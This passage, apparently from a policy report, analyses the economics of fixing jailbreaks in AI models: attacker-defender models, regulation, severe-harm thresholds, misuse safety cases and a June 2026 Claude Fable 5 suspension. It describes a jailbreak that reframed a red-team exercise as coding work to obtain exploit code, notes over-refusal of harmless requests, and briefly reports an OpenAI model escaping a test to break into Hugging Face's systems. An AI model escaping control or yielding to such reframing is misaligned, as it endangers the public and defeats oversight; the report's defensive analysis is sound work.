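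If the attacker's search finds the weakness at rate *A*, the chance that the attacker gets there first is *A*/(*A* + *m*). The attack then works for an average time of 1/*μ* before the repair. The attacker searches harder until the extra effort costs more than the extra access is worth. At that point, the chance of a successful attack is

*p* = 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*),

where *θ* is the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by the finds per unit of effort and divided by the cost of that effort. Once *mμ* reaches *θ*, the attacker does best by not searching at all. Faster repair therefore deters attackers as well as limiting the damage, because it shortens the time in which they can use what they find.

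The defender minimises its spending plus its expected loss, which is proportional to *p*/*μ*. Deterring the attacker completely may cost more than the loss it prevents, in which case the best plan lets some attacks succeed. If testing and repair are both expensive enough, the best plan is to spend nothing more.

In one of the paper's examples, *m* and *μ* both start at 1 and *θ* is 4, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Spending on testing alone lowers the success rate to a third and leaves the attacker with an average of 0.33 units of access per opportunity. Spending on both testing and repair results in the same success rate but lowers average access to 0.20 units. A provider that tracked only how often attackers succeeded would see no difference between the two plans.

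Repair matters most where attacks are cheap. In another experiment, Majumdar and Chavan cut the attacker's cost to an eighth, and the best plan put all the new money into repair. It reduced average access to 0.30 units, from 0.79 under the best plan that spent only on testing, and the defender's total cost to 4.10, from 6.57. The attacker still succeeded about 73% of the time, compared with 79% under the testing-only plan. This suggests that a provider whose model costs only $58 to jailbreak may gain more from finding and closing jailbreaks quickly than from trying to prevent them all.

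In the decision rule, *r*₀ is an average over periods when attackers have a working jailbreak and periods when they don't. Shortening the periods when they have one lowers the average, and may cause fewer false refusals than a stricter filter would. The model omits false refusals, and Majumdar and Chavan chose its numbers as illustrations rather than fitting them to real attacks. The model also assumes that loss is proportional to time, which suits a stream of phishing emails much better than a single answer that does all its damage at once.

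### Attackers who use another model

A fix prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, which is what *u* measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several. The outcome then depends on whether the attacker first gives up, attracts the attention of security staff or finds a model that complies. FAR.AI concludes that security depends greatly on the weakest frontier model the attacker can reach.

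Because attackers can switch to a weaker competitor, the provider of a strong model has less reason to fix its jailbreaks. The provider of the weakest model has more reason to, since a fix there removes the easiest alternative for all attackers. But that provider doesn't receive the benefit, which goes to the public and to rivals, whose own fixes become more effective.

Two providers with the same weakness can therefore both leave it unfixed even though both would gain from fixing it together. In the worked example with harm of $1,000 per bypass, suppose *u* is 0.1 before the rival fixes the weakness and 0.5 afterward. The fix would save the provider $80,000 a month if the rival has not fixed its model, well below the $225,000 cost, and $400,000 a month if it has. Each provider gains from acting only if the other acts too, so a shared minimum standard could be worth more than the same effort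 by one company.

Models with openly available weights are the hardest alternative to remove, because anyone can run a copy without the provider's filters. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities, points out that open weights replace access charges with the costs of computation, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheaper model may also produce more candidate vulnerabilities, with a smaller share of them real. The paper recommends comparing models by the total cost of reaching a fixed level of quality.

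The same comparison would give a better estimate of *u*. If an open model can explain a common scam as well as the guarded one, *u* is close to zero for that request. If the open model gives an attacker an unreliable answer that takes an expert weeks to check, *u* may be close to one. A provider shouldn't use the same value for every request. It also has an incentive to choose a low value, since each company can point to other companies' models as the alternative.

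### Comparison with other security spending

Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model is a standard starting point for deciding how much to spend on information security. A firm that spends *z* has a probability *S*(*z*) of a breach that would cost it *L*, so it chooses *z* to minimise its total expected cost, *z* + *S*(*z*) · *L*. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For the two kinds of *S*(*z*) that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

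That limit can mislead a provider considering a single fix. At $1,000 per bypass, the provider in the example expects to lose $500,000 a month without the fix, and 37% of that is about $184,000. The fix costs $225,000 and saves $400,000, so it is well worth buying even though its cost exceeds the limit. The limit applies to the best level of spending on a smooth curve, where a firm can always spend slightly less. Exceeding it is a reason to look for a cheaper partial fix, such as the lower threshold, but not a reason to reject the full fix if none exists.

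In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker doesn't respond to the defence. Majumdar and Chavan credit Ebel and Mitra with adding an attacker who does, and with distinguishing the spending needed to discourage an attack from the spending that is best for the defender. All of these models include only the defender's own losses, so working out whether a fix is worth its cost to society, rather than just to the provider, requires adding the harm to everyone else.

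Payment companies make a similar argument about fraud. A card company could stop nearly all fraud by declining every unusual purchase, but it would lose far more from angry customers and abandoned sales than it saved. It should therefore tighten its checks only until preventing another dollar of fraud costs a dollar in lost business, which leaves some fraud in place.

The same argument applies to jailbreaks, since a filter with a bypass rate of zero would have to refuse a huge number of harmless requests. Under the decision rule, a provider moving its threshold should accept up to *u* · *h* · *s*/*c* extra false refusals for each bypass it prevents. With the invented inputs and harm of $200 per bypass, the limit is 400 for the provider and 2,000 for society.

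The comparison with fraud is weaker when it comes to who bears the harm. Banks and merchants bear much of the cost of card fraud, so their preferred fraud rate may be fairly close to society's. But a woman whose photo someone sexualises can't undo the harm the way a cardholder can reverse a charge. Fraud losses also usually have an upper limit, such as the balance of an account, while some kinds of jailbreak harm have none. So although the best jailbreak rate is above zero, a provider's current rate may still be too high.

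### What makes the provider bear more of the harm

Liability raises *s* directly. If courts made providers pay for all the harm their models contributed to, *s* would be 1 and the two rules would give the same answer. In practice, a victim has to show which service was responsible. This is often possible for an image a chatbot posted publicly, but much harder for a fraud that began in a private chat. American courts haven't settled the question of liability, and they have yet to rule on the suits Virginia and Oregon brought over Grok.

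European law now provides a stronger incentive to prevent one kind of harm. A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers video and audio, but not chat answers about weapons or hacking, so it doesn't raise *s* for those.

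The ban applies to a provider in two cases. In the first, the system's purpose is to produce such material. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quoting the law). Adequate safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

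The law doesn't require a bypass rate of zero. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats preventive measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The measures must take account of foreseeable bypasses, and when someone reports a bypass, the provider must take corrective measures if these are reasonable for the system. The preamble gives no figure for what counts as sufficient. Because the standard depends on the state of the art, a provider that leaves its filter unchanged could fall below it when rivals improve theirs.

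Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €700,000.

Such a fine doesn't rise with each bypass, so it fits better as a separate term in the rule. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could reduce its monthly chance of the maximum fine, €700 million, by 0.05 percentage points. The reduction would be worth €350,000 a month, more than the whole cost of the fix in the example. The actual chance is unknown, because the ban is only days old and regulators haven't yet shown through a fine how they will apply it.

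The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and that individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta, under a different law, what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. In Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. According to the same article, the ban is particularly hard to enforce against services hosted outside the EU. Companies with European revenue to lose therefore have the strongest incentive to improve their safeguards, and some users may move to services without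 European revenue.

Customers can add to the pressure. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules, advises businesses that use other companies' image tools to review the warranties in their contracts and ask suppliers to confirm that safeguards are in place. It says suppliers should be able to produce test evidence and a process for acting on reported misuse. A provider that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. FAR.AI wants governments to make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts. Losing one contract worth $5 million a year would cost a provider about $417,000 a month in revenue, so a single large buyer could change the provider's decision about a fix.

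### Why reputational loss is hard to price

The rule spreads the provider's losses evenly over all bypasses, but bad publicity comes in rare, large events. Suppose each bypass has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a scandal that costs the provider $10 million. Preventing 4,000 bypasses a month would then save $400,000 a month on average, enough to justify the fix in the example. But with 5,000 bypasses a month and no fix, the provider would still have a 55% chance of having no scandal in a year. After such a year, a manager with a one-year budget could easily conclude that the fix would have wasted money.

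The provider's loss may also depend little on the harm. The alleged jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline worked only on a narrow set of cyber requests. In such a case, *s* can exceed 1, which gives the provider a reason to block more than society would want. For example, after one public embarrassment, a company might refuse thousands of harmless requests to avoid another.

Outside pressure can also steer a company towards the wrong fix. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is about AI systems acting against their developers, but its reasoning applies here. A developer that cares about safety for its own sake will choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, while one under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose those that satisfy its critics most cheaply. For jailbreaks, that might mean blocking the exact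 prompt in a news story but not its variants. A higher *s* therefore helps most when the people applying the pressure can measure the bypass rate themselves.

### The dispute over whether hardening is good value

The critic in the online discussion of prefilling didn't want AI companies to put jailbreak resistance first. The critic tentatively thought it would be good for the world if companies offered the public models with no refusal training alongside guarded ones, but worried mainly that this might set a bad precedent for much more powerful models.

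Much of this argument is about *K*. Engineers can't spend the time they use on jailbreaks on other problems. The critic considered the danger of future systems escaping human control far more important, and cared less about holding companies responsible for harms on the order of $30 billion a year if that took time away from work on this danger. On this view, *K* should include the value of the best alternative use of the staff's time, which could be much more than their salaries.

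The critic still thought that strong safeguards combined with unrestricted access for researchers would probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test compared with making no effort. The critic was also somewhat sympathetic to the idea that a company's benefits should exceed its costs by enough that it could buy insurance for its activities. That standard would probably require strong resistance to jailbreaks once models could help more with biological weapons. Models have become much more capable since that discussion, which took place when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in use, so *h* is probably higher now for the most dangerous topics.

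*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by FAR.AI, states that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and other companies already used defences against those attacks in their products. FAR.AI argues that other developers can now adopt these proven defences.

FAR.AI's results are good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could have had stronger safeguards, since both come from companies with ample resources. The results don't show that each missing safeguard would have been worth its cost, because they cover how hard the models were to jailbreak but not false refusals, lost customers or the harm that a bypass causes.

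The two positions are closer than they look. A provider can choose weak safeguards because *s* is low, and FAR.AI would be right to call that a choice even if the provider's calculations were correct. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of *h* and what else the same engineers could be doing. Neither side has published estimates of *h* or *u* that would resolve this disagreement.

### What providers have said about their reasons

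Providers have given some of their reasons publicly. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic explained their companies' choices about prefilling, and Anthropic explained why it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. In these cases, the companies openly weighed preventing bypasses against keeping their models useful.

No provider seems to have publicly put a dollar value on a bypass, estimated its own share of the harm or said that it left a known jailbreak open because a fix would cost too much. The idea that providers follow the private rule is an inference from their incentives. When a jailbreak stays open for months, the provider may be following that rule, or it may be unaware of the jailbreak, unable to reproduce it or waiting for a fix that covers the whole family. Internal records of what the provider knew, which fixes it considered and what it expected them to cost could help distinguish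 these explanations, and lawsuits like Virginia's may make some of those records public.

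## Deciding when a bypass could cause severe harm

The general rule for pricing a fix works best for harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as scams. But very few people attempt biological, chemical or major cyber attacks, so the total number of bypasses is a poor guide to the danger they pose. One success may be enough to cause severe harm, and nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is released. The damage could also exceed the value of everything the provider owns.

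OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It focuses on harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI prioritizes biological threats over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. Victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems, but the attack may spread within hours, leaving little time to respond.

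### A fix that depends on an unmeasured probability

Suppose 20 capable attackers a year try to get a model's help with a catastrophic attack. A fix cuts each attacker's chance of a bypass from 50% to 10%, so the expected number of bypasses falls from ten a year to two. A catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm, equivalent to 1,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. If *p* is the chance that a bypass leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the fix saves society

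20 × (0.5 − 0.1) × *p* × $10 billion = *p* × $80 billion a year.

The fix costs $2.7 million a year, the same as the $225,000 a month in the earlier example. All these inputs are invented.

| Chance that a bypass leads to catastrophe | Harm prevented each year | Gain or loss after paying for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 million | +$5.3 million |
| 1 in 30,000 | $2.7 million | About zero |
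| 1 in 100,000 | $0.8 million | −$1.9 million |

The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and waiting for evidence would not help much. By the rule of three, a provider would need to observe about 30,000 of these bypasses without a catastrophe to rule out a chance above 1 in 10,000 per bypass, which would take 3,000 years at ten bypasses a year. A decade without a catastrophe would show only that the chance was probably below 3%, and at 3% the fix would be worth $2.4 billion a year.

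The 50% and 10% are each attacker's chances of success over a whole campaign. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, those chances correspond to success rates of about 0.7% and 0.1% per attempt. A test with 500 prompts would produce three or four bypasses before the fix and probably none or one after it, so a provider could easily miss the improvement.

A fix may be worth more if an attacker needs several bypasses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests that classifiers could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for processes with many steps, assuming the steps are independent and equally difficult. If an attacker needed five independent bypasses, cutting the chance of each from 50% to 10% would cut the chance of all five succeeding from about 3% to 1 in 100,000. But with a universal jailbreak, the steps would not be independent, because the same technique could work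 at every step.

### Harm larger than the provider could pay

Liability for the full harm would normally align a provider's interests with society's, but not when the harm exceeds the provider's assets. A company with $1 billion would lose everything whether a court ordered it to pay $1 billion or $10 billion. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the fix would save that company an expected $0.8 million a year instead of $8 million. The company would be better off without the fix, even if courts held it liable for all the damage.

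With these inputs, the fix is worth the cost to a fully liable provider only if the provider has more than about $3.4 billion to lose. Few companies could pay for damage on the scale described in OpenAI's definition. Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive if the cover were large enough and the premium fell when safeguards improved, but the insurer would have to estimate the same unknown probability. These limits are a good reason to require safeguards in advance instead of relying on damages afterwards.

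### Capability thresholds

Most developers measure what a model can do and add safeguards once it reaches a set level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, explains this choice. A limit on risk itself would be more direct, but future risks are too uncertain to estimate reliably. A limit on training computation is easy to apply, but more computation doesn't always make a model more dangerous.

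OpenAI has two levels for each domain. At High, it requires safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires them during development.

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human intervention |
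| Cyber | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

These thresholds determine when a model needs safeguards, but they don't set a maximum bypass rate. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It chooses how to measure each safeguard and what level the safeguard must reach, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the result is good enough. Other companies' wording leaves similar room for judgement. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to "material" uplift and Google DeepMind's to "sufficient" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such terms make companies hard to compare.

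GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached it, the company paused internal work that couldn't meet stricter controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and set out the safeguards for release.

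By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching its highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the company was revising the rules while deciding whether its own model met them. OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone quoting an OpenAI threshold should name the policy it comes from.

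### What the companies report about remaining jailbreaks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having eliminated jailbreaks at these levels. OpenAI reports that Astra's own refusals stopped 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says some reusable jailbreaks probably remain, and it retests Astra against reusable ones found in earlier periods.

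In its risk report, Anthropic assesses "highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks" as a separate threat, including how available they are and how the company remedies them. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the system card for Claude Opus 5 shows better resistance to prompt injection but more susceptibility to harmful requests presented as fiction, role-play or mock-ups. NeuralTrust also notes that Anthropic's safety results are consistently better in its own app than through the bare API. A provider should therefore estimate severe risks separately for each way of reaching the model.

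### Safety margins and vetted access

The possibility of severe harm justifies a much wider safety margin. If a bypass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, preventing it is worth $1 million to society. If a false refusal costs 5 cents, society should accept up to 20 million of them to prevent one bypass. But these refusals fall mostly on scientists and security staff. If each one wastes $200 of a specialist's time, the limit drops to 5,000. If the chance of catastrophe is also lower, at 1 in 100,000, the limit drops to 500.

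Anthropic adjusts the margin to the model. It gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. According to NeuralTrust, the safeguards on Opus 5 let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search on compiled programs. This probably helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders usually have the source code of their own software.

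Vetted access lets a provider keep the wide margin for the public without refusing the specialists who need the model most. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full power. OpenAI's access programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives a wider group of organisations general models for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for finding and confirming security flaws.

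Vetting can also fail. If one of the 20 attackers in the example got vetted access, perhaps by stealing an account, that attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak. The expected number of attackers who get the model's help would rise from 2 to 2.9 a year, which would undo more than a tenth of the fix's benefit. Providers therefore need to monitor vetted accounts too.

### Bans, delayed monitoring and withheld releases

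A provider can tolerate some bypasses if it catches the attacker before the harm occurs. In its framework, OpenAI accepts this as one of three arguments for releasing a dangerous model. The other two are that malicious users can't get the capability out of the model and that the people with access can be trusted. Anthropic's risk report also lists delayed monitoring, access controls and rapid response alongside real-time classifiers. Monitoring works best against an attacker who needs months of help with laboratory work, because a ban could end the project.

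The developer can also leave a capability out of the model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, Opus 5 is weaker at the most worrying cyber and biological tasks partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. A jailbreak can't extract a skill the model doesn't have, but legitimate users lose that skill too.

Withholding a model prevents public misuse but gives up all of the model's benefits. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which cover more than jailbreaks. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company acknowledged that pausing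 training and evaluation of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position.

### The misuse safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use one to turn red-team results into an estimate of annual harm. Its example covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks attempting a large-scale attack.

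Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person gets answered and how long it takes. If a red-teamer does something that would normally lead to a ban, the developer adds time to the score instead of closing the account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account, which determines how much time to add.

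The developer then estimates the risk in three situations: with no AI assistant, with an unguarded one and with the guarded one. In each case,

annual risk = *a* × *D* × the average of *p*(*T*),

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, *T* is the time a novice is willing to spend and *p*(*T*) is the chance of success after that time. The assistant's uplift is the risk with it minus the risk without it. (The printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

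Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing the attacker down. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and spends *E*(*r*) days evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered, then

*p*(guarded, at *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(unguarded, at *r*/*Q* days).

Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and can ask for five a day. An unguarded model would supply them in 60 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 120 days, the novice gets all the answers after 180 days, and many novices would have given up by then.

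In a hypothetical year with 20 attempts, ten novices give up after 60 days and ten after 180. A successful attempt would cause $10 billion of harm.

| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | Chance after 180 days | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 1 in 20,000 | $5 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $110 million |
| Guarded assistant | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |

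The safeguards cut the assistant's uplift from $105 million a year to $5 million. If the developer had set its limit at $20 million, it could release the model only with the safeguards.

A newly published universal jailbreak could remove most of that protection. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and watch for jailbreaks on the internet and black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one of their simulations, novices still needed time to carry out an attack after all the safeguards failed, so the risk took three months to cross the limit. A one-month response was fast enough with those inputs.

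The method doesn't work for fast attacks, which the researchers leave as an open problem. It is therefore better suited to a biological weapon that takes months to make than to a cyberattack that someone could launch the same day. It also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which may be wrong if the jailbreak is widely publicised. The example also leaves out skilled groups. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company frameworks generally leave them out too, even though they may be able to do the most harm.

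Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose pessimistic values to be safe, but making every value pessimistic may produce a false alarm that burdens the company for no benefit. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, but it mentioned them alongside evidence of models' aligned behaviour, so they may deal mainly with models acting against instructions rather than people misusing them.

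### Which inputs have evidence

| Input | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Mostly expert judgement |
| Effort to bypass | Hours and dollars spent finding jailbreaks in several models |
| Time to detection | Some figures on how many harmful conversations review catches, but few on how quickly |
| Uplift | Controlled studies of laboratory work and written protocols |
| Harm from a success | Past disasters and expert judgement |

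The best evidence on uplift in the laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measured what an attacker would gain from a complete bypass.

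Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't show whether AI lowered the success rate or raised it substantially. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group got further through almost every stage. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

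If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, about 30% of the successes among people who use it would not have happened otherwise. At the top of the interval, the share would be 62%. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 chance in the first example covered every catastrophe that followed a bypass, including those the attacker could have caused anyway. Counting only 30% of them would reduce the fix's benefit from $8 million to $2.4 million a year, slightly less than its cost. Counting 62% would give a benefit of about $5 million, which is more than the fix costs.

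The trial has other limits. Far fewer of the internet group completed the core tasks than the 18.8% the researchers had expected, which left them only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants were not expert users of AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

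The effect is larger for written work. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. A good protocol doesn't teach someone to handle cells, which may be why both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

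### Objections to stronger safeguards

The laboratory trial is weak support for relaxing filters now, because it couldn't rule out a 2.6-fold effect and later models are more capable. For novices in 2025, uplift may have been small, and strict filters may have cost more than they saved. But even a small uplift can matter when the harm is very large. In the $10 billion example, each extra 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per bypass adds $0.8 million to the fix's annual value.

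Another objection is that attackers can switch to open models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated, from data up to late 2025, that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If an open model caught up after six months, the fix in the example would prevent four extra bypasses instead of eight. At 1 in 10,000, that would be worth $4 million, still more than the fix costs for a full year. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, and safeguards matter again each time a new closed model moves ahead.

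OpenAI partly accepts the objection in its framework. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A rival's release does not by itself lower a model's biological rating, because OpenAI measures High capability against the tools available in 2021.

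The simple calculation leaves out the harm of blocking defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An engineer at the security company Illumio told ITPro that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident. A fix worth a net $5.3 million a year would do more harm than good if it delayed the response to one real attack each year and the delay added $6 million to the damage.

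OpenAI argues that defenders should get these capabilities early enough to find and fix flaws before attackers do. It also acknowledges that stronger safeguards can interfere with legitimate work, according to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident*. The company reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. But SecureBio's biology test found more false refusals than with GPT-5.6 Sol, so better training hasn't removed the trade-off for specialists.

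Vetted access is the best reply to this objection, provided defenders can get it before they need it. A hospital or small software company that applies during an attack may wait too long for approval. Providers could reduce this problem by approving incident-response firms in advance and letting them use the model on behalf of any victim.

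## Responding to a reported jailbreak

A provider may learn of a jailbreak from a customer, a bounty hunter, another company's researchers or a screenshot on social media. It then has to work out how serious the jailbreak is and what to do about it, possibly while attackers are already using it. A sensible order of work is:

1. Reproduce the jailbreak on the live system.
2. Measure its uplift by trying the same tasks on other available models and tools.
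3. Rate its severity.
4. Choose a patch.
5. Test the patch on variants of the jailbreak and on harmless traffic.
6. Deploy the patch and review what it blocks.
7. Tell the reporter, other affected companies and, once it is safe, the public.
8. Retune the filter to let through harmless requests that the patch blocks.

If the early signs are bad enough, the provider can put a crude temporary block in place before it finishes the second step.

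### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

A jailbreak report about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had far-reaching consequences. Anthropic released the model on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also set the unusually wide safety margin described earlier, so Fable 5 refused many harmless security requests from its first day.

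Researchers at Amazon soon got past the safeguards by rephrasing a red-teaming exercise as ordinary coding work, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been available for three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the effect inside Anthropic, where many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work.

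The government's reasoning is known mostly from secondhand accounts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the concern as straightforward, because a frontier model that can be jailbroken for offensive hacking is a national security risk. The concern had some basis, since according to Techzine, the National Security Agency had a Mythos model breaking into classified systems within hours. Three days after launch, officials had little way of knowing whether Amazon's technique elicited only routine work or could also unlock the underlying model's other capabilities.

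An Anthropic source told Axios that company officials had argued the opposite to the administration, saying that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Moussouris has long experience judging such reports, though Anthropic gave her this one. Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

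Neither side had an agreed outside rating to appeal to. Anthropic later pointed out that there was no common standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to act.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

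### Reproducing a report and measuring uplift

Model outputs are partly random, so a genuine jailbreak can fail when the provider first tries it. If a technique works 5% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The provider should test with the same model version, settings and type of account as the reporter, and record which layer let the request through. An apparent jailbreak may turn out to be a software bug, as happened in Anthropic's first bounty programme, and need a different repair.

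To measure uplift, the provider gives the same tasks to other models. Anthropic says many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It says every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If so, the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker very little that wasn't already available.

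This comparison covers what Amazon got out of Fable 5, which may be less than the technique could have produced. The provider should also try the jailbreak on tasks that only the unguarded model can do. Suppose an unguarded model finds 30 of 40 difficult flaws and the best alternative finds 10. If the guarded model finds 12 with the jailbreak, the attacker has recovered a tenth of the unguarded model's advantage; if it finds 28, nine tenths. The two jailbreaks could look identical on easy flaws that every model finds. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't publish results from such a test.

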